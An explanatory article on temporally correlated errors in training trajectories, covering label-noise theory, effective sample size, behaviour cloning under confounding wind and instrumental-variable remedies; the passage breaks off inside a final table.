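# Temporally correlated errors in training data and confident wrong behaviour

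## What temporally correlated errors are and what i.i.d. analysis assumes

Temporally correlated errors are mistakes in ordered data where a mistake at one step changes, and usually raises, the probability of a mistake at later steps of the same record. They matter in machine learning because people train driving systems, robots and language models on trajectories, which are ordered sequences of steps from one run. A trajectory might be a pilot's demonstration flight, a chain of thought (the written-out reasoning that leads to an answer) or the log of a software agent.

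Two hypothetical training sets each hold 100 trajectories of ten steps, and 100 of the 1,000 steps in each set are wrong. In the scattered set, the wrong steps fall at random across all the trajectories. In the clustered set, ten trajectories are wrong from start to finish and the other ninety contain no mistakes.

| | Scattered set | Clustered set |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps out of 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
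| Trajectories with at least one wrong step | about 65 | 10 |
| Chance of a wrong step straight after a wrong one | about 10% | 100% |
| Chance of a wrong step straight after a right one | about 10% | 0% |

The marginal error rate is the share of all steps that are wrong, regardless of where the errors occur. It is 10% in both sets, so an analysis that uses only this rate cannot distinguish them.

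### Where recurring errors come from

*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pilot flying a quadcopter in persistent wind. The wind pushes the craft off the pilot's intended heading, and the log records the actual heading for as long as the wind blows. Other examples include a driver whose car has sticky brakes and a seller whose raw material costs push the price away from the intended profit margin. The people in these cases may have misjudged nothing, and the records are inaccurate only as evidence of what they meant to do.

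Annotators are another source of correlated errors. In sleep medicine, an expert assigns one of five stages to every 30-second stretch of a whole night's recording. *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep* (Anderer, Ross and colleagues, 2023) describes one night that twelve experts scored independently. Their totals for N1, the lightest stage of sleep, ranged from 23.5 to 134 minutes, and all twelve agreed on only 36.9% of the 1,057 stretches. Careless slips would largely cancel over a night, so the totals probably differed because each expert tends to interpret the rules in a consistent way. The spread doesn't show which expert was right, but a recording scored by one person will carry that person's interpretation throughout. *Exploiting labels from multiple experts in automated sleep scoring* (Nasiri, Ganglberger and colleagues, 2023) describes imprecise labels as the limit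 on automated sleep staging, particularly where one person annotated the data set.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to write this down. They split the error in a label into three parts,

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt},$$

where $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of item $j$, $\rho_i$ is the stable tendency of annotator $i$, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is situational noise such as fatigue or distraction on occasion $t$. Much of the machine-learning literature, they point out, treats label noise as homogeneous or purely random. When one person labels a whole recording, $\rho_i$ is the same at every step and pushes every label the same way. A tired afternoon might do something similar for the length of a session.

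Chew and colleagues also caution that disagreement is not always error, since each annotator may have a different true label on subjective tasks. Calling a step wrong therefore requires a standard, and Swamy and colleagues use what the expert would do if asked about the current state.

Worked solutions produce recurring errors differently, because later lines build on earlier ones. A wrong sign in line two can spoil every line after it, even if the reasoning in those lines is sound. In the windy flight, the mistakes share a cause, and none of them has to cause the next. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a related example, in which a small open reasoning model tried to solve a contest problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model misapplied the test for divisibility by 11 and reached a contradiction. It then restarted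 and made the same mistake again, several times over. This is a trained model's output, but it would become training data if a developer collected such solutions, unchecked, to teach another model.

### What the i.i.d. assumption buys

Statistical learning theory most often assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), as Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi (2022) note in *Learning from many trajectories*. Each example then comes from the same distribution and carries no information about the others. In symbols, as in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), the probability of the whole data set is the product of the probabilities of its members:

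$$p(z_1,\dots,z_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(z_i).$$

The practical benefit is averaging. If each of $B$ values has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their mean is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar z)=\frac{\sigma^2}{B}+\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j).$$

For i.i.d. values, the covariances are zero and only the first term remains, so ten times as much data gives a tenth of the variance. Positive covariance adds to the variance and makes it fall more slowly as data is added. The same formula applies to the gradient estimates used to train neural networks.

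Suppose an analyst uses each of the two training sets to estimate the error rate of the process that produced it. One step, scored 1 if wrong and 0 if right, has variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. For the scattered set, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.09/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. In the clustered set, all ten steps of a trajectory have the same value, so the analyst has only 100 independent values and the standard error is √(0.09/100), or 3 percentage points. The clustered set contains 1,000 steps, but its effective sample size, meaning the number of independent examples that would carry as much information, is 100.

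Correlated errors are different from correlated inputs. Successive frames from a drive look alike even if every label is right. Theorists have studied this dependence between inputs closely, and their results vary with the problem. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes a standard guarantee for imitation learning whose error shrinks with the number of trajectories but not with their length, because the samples within a trajectory depend on one another. *Learning Hamiltonians from Trajectory Data with Kernel Methods* (2026) reports an experiment on recovering the energy function of a physical system. The number of observations stayed at 400 while the number of independent trajectories fell from 400 to 25, and the reconstruction error rose steadily under one of the numerical methods.

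Tu and colleagues reach a more hopeful result for linear regression. With $m$ trajectories of length $T$ and inputs of dimension $n$, the worst-case error is of order $n/(mT)$ once $m$ is at least of order $n$, which is the same rate that $mT$ independent examples would give. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) covers a wider range of models, for which the effective sample size can also approach the total number of steps, $mT$. An analysis that treats each trajectory as a single data point gives an effective sample size of only $m$.

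However, the result of Tu and colleagues requires the noise in each label to average zero given all the earlier inputs and noise. Wind that persists from one step to the next violates this condition. So does the clustered set, where one wrong step means the next is certain to be wrong too. The theorem may therefore give no guarantee when errors are correlated, even though it allows correlated inputs.

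### How a learner copies trajectories

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. It treats the demonstrator's actions as labels and uses supervised learning to predict them from the observed state. The result is a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Foster and colleagues write a trajectory of $H$ steps as pairs of states and actions, $(x_1,a_1),\dots,(x_H,a_H)$, and analyse the version of behaviour cloning that minimises the log loss over $n$ trajectories:

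$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi_h(a_h^i\mid x_h^i)}.$$

The loss is large when the policy gives low probability to an action that the demonstrator took. Minimising it is the same as maximum-likelihood estimation, which means choosing the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Language models train on the same objective, with the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action and the preceding text as the state.

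Suppose that every step offers one right and one wrong action, and that the learner sees nothing that distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones. If it gives the right action probability $p$, the loss on either training set is $900\log(1/p)+100\log(1/(1-p))$, which is minimised at $p=0.9$. The arrangement of the errors doesn't affect this loss, because the loss is a sum over steps. The arrangement does matter if the learner can observe the earlier steps of its trajectory and recognise a wrong one. On the clustered set, the best fit then gives the right action a probability of zero after a wrong step. A driving policy that sees only the current camera frame is closer to the first case, and a language model that sees the whole preceding text is closer to the second.

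Temperature controls how a trained policy's probabilities become actions. At temperature $T$, the system picks each action with probability proportional to $\pi(a)^{1/T}$. A temperature of one leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature makes the most probable action more likely. Greedy decoding, the limit at temperature zero, always takes the most probable action. If the policy assigns probability 0.9 to the correct action and 0.1 to a wrong one, greedy decoding never errs, while sampling at temperature one errs in a tenth of all steps.

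These errors can come from the data or from learning. A data error is a wrong label or action in the training data. A learning error is a gap between the training distribution and what the trained model predicts. A policy that gives the right action a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1 matches the scattered set exactly, including its mistakes, so it has no learning error. A policy that gives the right action a probability of one behaves better but has a learning error, because it departs from the data. Foster and colleagues do not assume that the demonstrator is optimal, so they define success as matching the demonstrator's performance, even if it is flawed. Pipis and colleagues use "temporally correlated errors" for learning errors, specifically the small misestimates that help send reasoning models into loops, so their findings do not directly show what happens when the training data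 itself is wrong.

The margin is the probability of the correct action minus the probability of the most likely wrong action. Both training sets have a margin of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the wrong steps were spread evenly over five wrong actions, each would have a probability of 0.02 and the margin would be 0.88.

The margin in the data can also be measured given the history. After a wrong step, this margin is still about 0.8 in the scattered set but −1 in the clustered set. "Margin" can also refer to the trained model's own scores, which need not match either figure.

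### Three meanings of confident wrong behaviour

People call a system confidently wrong when it keeps repeating the same wrong action. Swamy and colleagues cite several studies of imitation learning in which policies kept repeating an action inappropriately. Such repetition is weak evidence about the underlying probabilities. Suppose a policy assigns probability 0.51 to a wrong action and 0.49 to the right one in some state. In that state, it errs about half the time at temperature 1, about 60% of the time at temperature 0.1, and every time under greedy decoding.

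The phrase can also mean that the model assigns the wrong action a high probability, say 0.99. An observer has to read the model's probabilities to establish this, because its behaviour may not reveal it. Such a model might never repeat an action if it meets a new state at each step and assigns the highest probability to a different wrong action in each. Raising the temperature slightly will break up repetition that comes from a near-tie between actions, but it will have little effect on how often the model takes an action with probability 0.99.

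Another kind of misplaced confidence is trust in an estimate that counts correlated examples as if they were independent. This confidence comes from the analyst or the statistical procedure, and the model may have no part in it. *StepCOPS* (2026), a method for certifying a lower bound on how well a language-model policy performs, tests this. Coverage, the share of trials in which the guarantee held, was 95.7% when the units of analysis were whole trajectories from independent runs. When the units were successive chunks, coverage fell to 91.8% and then to 83.9% as the correlation between chunks grew. For that method, putting an estimated effective sample size into the exact formula does not validly fix the problem. Sampling temperature has no bearing on it either, because the error is in how the examples are counted.

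### Four accounts of what a learner does

Researchers have described several routes from recurring errors to wrong behaviour:

- Errors average out when most labels are right, but correlated errors do so more slowly because they supply fewer independent examples.
- A lasting hidden cause, such as steady wind, affects both the states and the actions in the record, and the learner mistakes the resulting association for the demonstrator's intention.
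- The learner makes its own errors correlated, by favouring the same options whenever a similar decision returns, even if the training data favours none of them.
- A sequence model reads earlier errors in a trajectory as evidence that more will follow, and predicts accordingly.

These accounts describe different mechanisms that can operate together, so evidence for one does not count against the others. Logs from a car with sticky brakes may contain far fewer independent examples than frames, and may also contain a false link between the car's position and the driver's choices. A policy trained on these logs may add repeated errors of its own, and if its inputs include its recent braking, it may treat one late stop as a sign of another.

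## The view that errors average out when most labels are right

The first account treats labels as votes, with the right ones outnumbering the wrong. Suppose that an input appears many times in the training data, that it has two possible labels, and that each recorded label is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. The margin in the data is then $(1-e)-e=1-2e$, which is positive whenever $e$ is below one half. For $k$ such labels, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average of independent values strays from its expectation) gives

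$$\Pr(\text{majority wrong})\le \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}k(1-2e)^2\right).$$

This bound falls below one in a million with 50 labels at an error rate of 10%, and with about 700 labels at 40%. If a learner fits the label frequencies and then decodes greedily, it outputs the majority label, so it can make fewer mistakes than the people who labelled its data.

### Independent errors in classical theory

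Real inputs seldom repeat exactly, so a learner has to pool evidence across different inputs. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved that this can work even when some labels are wrong. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers during a period when staff search every traveller. Some searches miss hidden contraband, and others incriminate ordinary travellers who had contraband planted in their luggage. The official picks the rule from a finite list of candidates that disagrees with the fewest recorded results.

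Consider a rule that is wrong about a share $d$ of travellers. It disagrees with the record when the rule is wrong and the record right, which has probability $d(1-e)$, and when the rule is right and the record wrong, which has probability $(1-d)e$. The total is

$$e+d(1-2e).$$

The correct rule disagrees with a share $e$ of the records. Any rule with a true error of at least $\varepsilon$ disagrees with at least $\varepsilon(1-2e)$ more. Independent errors therefore narrow the gap between good and bad rules, but they never change the order, and the official only needs enough examples to see the gap. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a sufficient number as

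$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2e_b)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta},$$

where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of candidate rules, $e_b$ is an upper bound on the error rate (itself below one half), and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure.

Angluin and Laird's official tolerates an error of 20% and a 2% chance that the training fails. If there are 1,000 candidate rules, the formula requires about 900 searches when 10% of the records are wrong and about 14,400 when 40% are. If every record were correct, 55 would be enough. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), any algorithm needs some increase of this kind as the error rate approaches one half.

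The formula is too pessimistic in another respect. *Noise in Classification* (2020) compares random errors with unrestricted ones, where the labels may depart from the best rule in any way. For linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions, the required number of examples is of order $d/\varepsilon$ with random errors and $d/\varepsilon^2$ with unrestricted ones. Neither figure accounts for computation, and Angluin and Laird also showed that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can be computationally intractable.

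One kind of mistake is often commoner than the other, since a search probably misses more smugglers than it invents. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), allowed the two rates to differ and corrected the training loss to compensate. When the rates are equal, the corrected loss on a recorded label $y$ is

$$\tilde\ell(y)=\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(y)-e\,\ell(-y)}{1-2e},$$

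where $-y$ is the opposite label. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the true label. On one synthetic data set, Natarajan and colleagues report more than 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

Because the correction works one example at a time, it stays right on average even if neighbouring flips are correlated, as long as each label's chance of a flip does not depend on the input. Correlation only makes the average over the whole data set less precise.

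### Deep networks trained on mostly wrong labels

Deep networks can memorise wrong labels, so it was not obvious that these results would carry over to them. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) tested this by keeping a fixed set of correctly labelled images and adding randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a small convolutional network reached 91% accuracy with 100 randomly labelled images for every clean one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 in every 101 labels were correct and about 10 named each wrong digit, which left the network a margin of roughly one percentage point to learn from.

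Networks tolerated fewer random labels when the images were harder to classify. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was about 85% with ten random labels for each clean one. On ImageNet, with five random labels for each clean one, the correct class was among the network's top five guesses about 70% of the time.

In another test on the digits, Rolnick and colleagues skewed the wrong labels towards particular classes. Performance stayed close to its level with uniform errors until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the correct one.

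Noise did raise the amount of data needed. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the network needed 2,000 clean labels when random ones outnumbered them ten to one, and 10,000 when the ratio was fifty to one. Counting the random labels too, the training set grew from 22,000 to 510,000, or about 23-fold, as the margin fell from 1/11 to 1/51. Angluin and Laird's inverse-square rule predicts growth of about 21-fold. The match is surprisingly close, given that their theorem is about two labels and finite lists of rules, but two data points are a weak test.

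Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, later gave a proof for errors spread evenly across the wrong classes. The proof covers networks whose estimated label probabilities converge to the true ones as data accumulates. With $K$ classes, such networks approach the best possible accuracy if the chance of a wrong label is below $(K-1)/K$ (90% for ten classes), because the correct label is then still the most common.

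In both the 2017 experiments and the 2022 proof, an error may depend on the image's class but not on the particular image, and no error affects the next example.

### Imitating many fallible experts

The same reasoning applies to models that imitate people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked when a model can outperform every expert who produced its training data. Their theory assumes that a randomly chosen expert answers each input and that the model has unlimited data. The model learns to give each answer the average of the experts' probabilities for it. When it samples at temperature one, it therefore earns the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's reward.

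Lowering the temperature moves probability towards the answer with the highest average probability, which amounts to a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing the most probable answer would also beat that expert. They give two cases where this holds. In one, a single expert sometimes picks an answer uniformly at random and otherwise picks the best one. The best answer remains the most frequent even if 90% of the picks are random. In the other, each expert is right about a different part of the subject and guesses elsewhere.

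The main experiment used models of 50 million parameters, trained to continue transcripts of human chess games from Lichess. Each model was trained only on games by players rated up to a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a sampling temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their data. The model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass it.

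The gains were concentrated in a small share of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the chess engine Stockfish estimated that cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by much more in those positions. This would make sense if weak players mostly play tolerable moves and blunder at different points.

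Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. In common positions, players rated up to 1500 made less varied moves than the weaker groups did. This explanation is plausible but not well established, because it rests on three models and players who make varied moves don't necessarily make independent mistakes.

The experiment also differs from the theory in a way that matters for trajectories. The theory picks a new expert for every input, but in a game one player makes all of White's moves. Most positions after about move 15 are also unique, so the model can't take a literal vote on them and has to generalise from similar ones.

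In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state more precisely that low-temperature sampling removes errors if the experts' errors are uncorrelated. To test this, they invented facts about fictional people and places and gave each simulated expert a fixed set of beliefs about them. An expert with a false belief repeated it whenever the subject came up, but the errors of different experts were independent. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature one, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts.

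Every run used ten million paragraphs, however many experts wrote them, so the improvement from adding experts came from having more independent sources. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions, so their errors are usually correlated. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because correct answers are then over-represented in the data.

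### What correlation costs

A short calculation gives the price of repeated errors. Take $N$ trajectories of $T$ steps, and score each step 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one score and $r$ the correlation between any two steps of the same trajectory, and assume that different trajectories are independent. Each of the $NT$ steps has $T-1$ companions in its own trajectory, so $NT(T-1)$ ordered pairs have covariance $r\sigma^2$ and all other pairs have none. The variance of the mean score is

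$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar z)=\frac{\sigma^2}{NT}+\frac{NT(T-1)\,r\sigma^2}{(NT)^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{NT}\bigl[1+(T-1)r\bigr].$$

Setting this equal to $\sigma^2/n$, the variance for $n$ independent scores, gives the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{NT}{1+(T-1)r}.$$

The scattered and clustered sets are the cases $r=0$ and $r=1$. For values of $r$ in between, lengthening the trajectories soon adds little, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $N/r$. With 100 trajectories and $r=0.1$, that limit is 1,000. The trajectories are equivalent to 526 independent steps if each has 10 steps, 917 if each has 100, and 991 if each has 1,000.

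This ceiling depends on distant steps being as strongly correlated as neighbouring ones. That may be true for an annotator with a fixed habit, but the effect of a gust of wind fades. If the correlation is multiplied by $\rho$ with every step, the effective sample size of long trajectories is about $NT(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, which keeps growing with $T$. With $\rho=0.9$, 19 steps count as one independent step.

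Some forms of dependence between errors do not make learning harder. Diochnos describes an adversary who may flip a label only when a biased coin lands heads, but who can base that choice on all the earlier examples and flips. The errors can then follow an elaborate pattern over time. Learning is still no harder than with random flips, provided that heads comes up less than half the time, because the adversary does the most damage by taking every chance to flip, and those chances are independent. In a data set where whole trajectories are right or wrong, however, one coin toss decides every step of a trajectory, so the errors at those steps are not independent.

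### What bounds for dependent data guarantee

The most common guarantees for sequential data assume mixing. A process mixes if its distant future is nearly independent of its present, and the mixing time $\kappa$ is roughly the number of steps this takes. A standard proof technique divides the data into blocks of that length and uses one point from each, so $NT$ steps count as about $NT/\kappa$ independent points. Tu and colleagues point out that the guarantee becomes vacuous as the mixing time goes to infinity. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* lists human dialogue, walking gaits and data from wearable sensors among the processes that do not mix.

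This discount is unnecessary for some problems. *Learning with little mixing* (2022) shows that, for regression with squared error, the mixing time affects only a higher-order term, which becomes negligible with enough data. The guarantees in *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery* that approach the full $NT$ don't rely on mixing at all, but two of their conditions are demanding. The model class must contain the process that generated the data, and the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the parameters can be estimated from the data, must keep growing with the length of a trajectory.

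Trajectories that are entirely right or entirely wrong fail the second condition, because the steps after the first give no further information about what share of trajectories are wrong. *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (2013) proves bounds for data from a mixture of processes, and such trajectories are a simple mixture of two. A single trajectory, however long, comes from only one of the two processes, so it cannot show how common the other is.

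An extreme case from Tu and colleagues helps distinguish correlated inputs from correlated errors. Each trajectory draws one random input and repeats it at every step. Learning is impossible however long the trajectories are if there are fewer of them than input dimensions. Once there are enough trajectories, the repeated steps help because each label has independent noise, so averaging $T$ labels divides the noise variance by $T$. If the noise were copied along with the input, all $T$ labels would be identical and the steps after the first would add no information.

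### An example with 21 trajectories

The figures in this example are calculated, not taken from a study. Each of 21 demonstrations visits a state with two possible actions 50 times, which gives 1,050 labels. Each demonstrator either always chooses the correct action in that state or always chooses the wrong one, and the chance of always choosing the wrong one is 40%. The expected margin in the data is therefore 0.2 in favour of the correct action.

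The wrong action wins the vote if at least 11 of the 21 demonstrators favour it:

$$\sum_{j=11}^{21}\binom{21}{j}(0.4)^j(0.6)^{21-j}\approx 0.17.$$

With 1,050 independent labels at the same error rate, the chance would be below one in a billion. The table adds two cases of partial correlation, and the last column uses a normal approximation for these.

| Correlation $r$ between visits | Effective sample size | Chance that the majority is wrong |
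|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,050 | below one in a billion |
| 0.1 | 178 | about 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 41 | about 10% |
| 1 | 21 | about 17% |

At an error rate of 10%, even fully correlated errors do little harm, because the chance that 11 or more of the 21 demonstrators are wrong is about one in a million. Correlation therefore endangers a majority vote mainly when the margin is small or the trajectories are few. The remedy is to add demonstrators. At the 40% error rate, having about 130 lowers the chance of a wrong majority to 1%, while extra visits by the original 21 leave it at 17%.

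The wrong majorities are usually narrow, with a vote of 11 to 10 or 12 to 9 in about four-fifths of them. In these cases, a learner that fits the frequencies gives the wrong action a probability of only 0.52 or 0.57, but greedy decoding picks that action on every visit.

An analyst could easily mistake a 12 to 9 vote for stronger evidence than it is, because each vote accounts for 50 labels and the result appears in the data as 600 wrong labels out of 1,050. If the labels are treated as independent, the proportion wrong is 4.6 standard errors above one half, which looks conclusive. But there were only 21 votes, so the proportion is really about 0.65 standard errors above one half, which is very little evidence.

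### Errors linked to the input or to the history

So far, correlation between errors has only reduced the amount of information in the data, and adding more trajectories has compensated for that. This depends on two assumptions about the errors, and both can fail in recorded trajectories.

The first assumption is that errors have at most a weak link to the input. Diochnos includes a model in which some inputs are mislabelled more often than others, as hard cases are by human experts, but the error rate must stay below one half for every input. Suppose instead that the overall rate is 10% because every label is wrong in a tenth of the states. The majority label is then wrong in all of those states, a bias that more data does not remove.

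An adversary who can choose the inputs as well as the labels does far more damage than random flips. Diochnos presents a proof, originally by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, that no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ if such an adversary controls a share $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the examples. For a target error of 10%, that share is about 9%, whereas a learner can tolerate random flips at any rate below 50%. In the proof, two candidate rules differ only on one rare input. The adversary presents that input with the wrong label as often as it occurs naturally with the right one, so the data looks the same whichever rule is true.

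The second assumption is that nothing the learner observes predicts an error. A vote count pools all the labels for a state, but a model that conditions on earlier steps can distinguish good trajectories from bad ones when errors are clustered, as they are in the clustered set. At the 10% error rate, the 21 demonstrations almost never produce a wrong majority, but after 49 visits with wrong actions in one demonstration, the best prediction for the fiftieth visit is another wrong action.

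## The view that a lasting hidden cause biases the learner

Persistent wind can make the errors recorded in a set of demonstrations depend on the state, as well as reducing the effective sample size. These state-dependent errors don't average out, however many flights the learner sees. Swamy and colleagues explain how this happens in imitation learning and propose two remedies. Other researchers argue that much of the repetitive behaviour of cloned policies has a different source, which doesn't require a hidden cause.

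### How one disturbance reaches both the state and the action

In the quadcopter example, wind that pushes the craft to the left shifts both its next position and the next recorded heading. Over many flights, being on the left therefore looks like a reason to steer less firmly to the right, or even to go further left. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) describes how a learner can learn this association and swerve more than the pilot did.

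The model of Swamy and colleagues has two equations:

$$s_t=\mathcal T(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad a_t=\pi_E(s_t)+u_t+u_{t-1}.$$

Here $\pi_E(s)$ is the action that the expert intends in state $s$, and $\mathcal T$ is the dynamics, which map a state and action to the next state. The shocks $u_t$ are independent and average zero, but each one alters two successive actions. The shock $u_{t-1}$ alters the action $a_{t-1}$, which affects the state $s_t$ through the dynamics, and it also alters the next action $a_t$ directly. The state $s_t$ and the recorded action $a_t$ therefore share noise. Statisticians call $u_{t-1}$ a confounder, an unobserved cause that affects both sides of the relationship they want to estimate.

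Behaviour cloning with a squared-error loss estimates $\mathbb E[a\mid s]$, the average recorded action over the moments when the state happened to be $s$. To act as the expert would, the learner needs $\mathbb E[a\mid do(s)]$ instead. This is the average action that would follow if someone placed the expert in state $s$. Placing the expert there breaks the link between the state and earlier shocks, so the noise averages zero and only the intended action $\pi_E(s)$ remains. In the recorded data, the link is intact:

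$$\mathbb E[a_t\mid s_t]=\pi_E(s_t)+\mathbb E[u_{t-1}\mid s_t].$$

The last term is the bias. It is nonzero because the shock helped produce the state, so the state carries information about the shock.

### A linear example

A one-dimensional case shows the size of the effect. Its figures follow from the equations below and do not come from a study. Let $s_t$ be the craft's distance from its intended path, and let

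$$s_{t+1}=s_t+a_t,\qquad a_t=-0.5\,s_t+u_t+u_{t-1},$$

where the shocks have variance $\sigma^2$. The pilot tries to halve the distance at every step.

Together, the equations give $s_{t+1}=0.5\,s_t+u_t+u_{t-1}$. The covariance between $s_t$ and $u_{t-1}$ is $\sigma^2$, so the long-run variance $V$ of the state satisfies $V=0.25V+2\sigma^2+\sigma^2$, which gives $V=4\sigma^2$. A regression of the recorded action on the state then converges to a slope of

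$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s_t,a_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(s_t)}=\frac{-0.5\times4\sigma^2+\sigma^2}{4\sigma^2}=-0.25.$$

The learner estimates that the pilot corrects a quarter of the distance at each step, when the pilot intends to correct half. More data reduces the standard error but not the bias. With 10,000 steps, the usual standard error of the slope is about 0.007, but the estimate is still wrong by 0.25. If the same amount of noise were independent across steps, the regression would converge to the correct slope of −0.5, so the bias comes entirely from the correlation.

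When the cloned policy flies in the same wind, its state follows $s_{t+1}=0.75\,s_t+u_t+u_{t-1}$ and has a variance of $8\sigma^2$, twice the pilot's. A second learner that cloned these flights would halve the correction again, to −0.125, and double the variance to $16\sigma^2$.

Validation on held-out flights would not reveal the problem. The cloned policy predicts the recorded actions with a mean squared error of $1.75\sigma^2$, while the pilot's true rule has an error of $2\sigma^2$. The wrong policy scores better because it partly predicts the wind, and the held-out flights contain the same kind of wind.

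### Past states as instruments

Econometricians have long dealt with confounders by using an instrument, a variable that supplies variation unconnected with the confounder. It has to meet three conditions:

- it is independent of the confounder
- it affects the outcome only through the input of interest
- it does affect that input.

Swamy and colleagues use the previous state, $s_{t-1}$, as the instrument. It was fixed before the shock $u_{t-1}$ occurred, it helps to determine the state $s_t$, and it influences the action at time $t$ only through $s_t$. Economists often have to argue at length that an instrument is valid, but Swamy and colleagues point out that the order of events provides a valid one here.

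In the linear example, the covariance between successive states is $3\sigma^2$. The instrumental estimate of the slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s_{t-1},a_t)}{\mathrm{Cov}(s_{t-1},s_t)}=\frac{-0.5\times3\sigma^2}{3\sigma^2}=-0.5,$$

which is the pilot's true rule. The estimate compares moments that followed different starting positions. Later shocks are the same on average whatever the starting position, so any average difference in the later actions must come from the difference in the later states.

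For policies that are not linear, the same idea becomes a condition on the errors that remain. At every past state $s$, the average gap between the next recorded action $a'$ and the policy's action in the next state $s'$ should be zero:

$$\mathbb E[a'-\pi(s')\mid s]=0.$$

Swamy and colleagues measure departures from this condition with the projected error, which is the root mean square of the left-hand side over the recorded states. Their two algorithms reduce this error in different ways.

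DoubIL applies imitation learning twice and needs a simulator of the dynamics:

1. It clones the demonstrations as usual, which gives a first policy that includes the bias.
2. From each recorded state, it uses the first policy and the simulator to generate possible next states.
3. It fits a second policy whose average action over the simulated states matches the action that the expert's log shows next.

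The next action in the log contains the shock from the demonstration, while the simulated states contain fresh noise, so the action and the states no longer share noise. The first policy's bias does no harm at this stage, because the policy is used to reproduce where the craft tends to go, including the effect of the wind.

The averaging in the third step matters because random scatter in an input flattens a regression line. In the linear example, a regression on single simulated states would give a slope of −0.28. Swamy and colleagues' pseudocode shows a plain regression, but their implementation averages over four simulated states, or eight for one of the harder tasks.

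ResiduIL needs no simulator. It sets up a game between the policy $\pi$ and an adversary $f$, which sees only the past state. The adversary tries to maximise, and the policy to minimise,

$$\mathbb E\left[2\,(a'-\pi(s'))\,f(s)-f(s)^2\right].$$

For a fixed policy, the adversary does best by predicting the average remaining error, $f(s)=\mathbb E[a'-\pi(s')\mid s]$, and the value of the game is the square of the projected error. The algorithm improves both players by alternating small gradient steps. If the policy in the linear example has a slope of −0.25, the average remaining error is −0.19 times the past state, which the adversary can exploit. At a slope of −0.5, only the later shocks remain, and the past state does not predict them.

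### The performance bound and longer-lasting noise

Swamy and colleagues prove a limit on how far such a policy can fall short of the expert. It applies to a task of $T$ steps with rewards between −1 and 1, where the learner faces the same kind of noise as the expert did. If the projected error is at most $\epsilon$, then

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\le c\,\kappa\,\epsilon\,T^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. The constant $c$ measures how much a small change in the intended action changes the distribution of noisy actions, and it equals one half for standard normal noise. The ill-posedness $\kappa$ is the largest possible ratio between a policy's true error on the expert's states and its projected error. A weak instrument gives a high $\kappa$, because a policy can then be badly wrong while its errors remain hard to predict from the past state.

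The bound is loose for long tasks. Total rewards can't differ by more than $2T$, so the bound is informative only when it is smaller than that. With 1,000 steps, $c=1/2$ and $\kappa=4/3$ (the value for the linear example), this requires $\epsilon$ to be below 0.003.

Longer-lasting noise makes the problem worse because a valid instrument must then come from an earlier state, which is a weaker predictor of the current one. The table extends the linear example to shocks that affect the current action and the next $H$ actions. The instrument is the state $H$ steps earlier, and $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the correlation in the third column.

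| Further actions affected, $H$ | Slope learned by cloning (true slope −0.5) | Correlation between state and instrument | Ill-posedness $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
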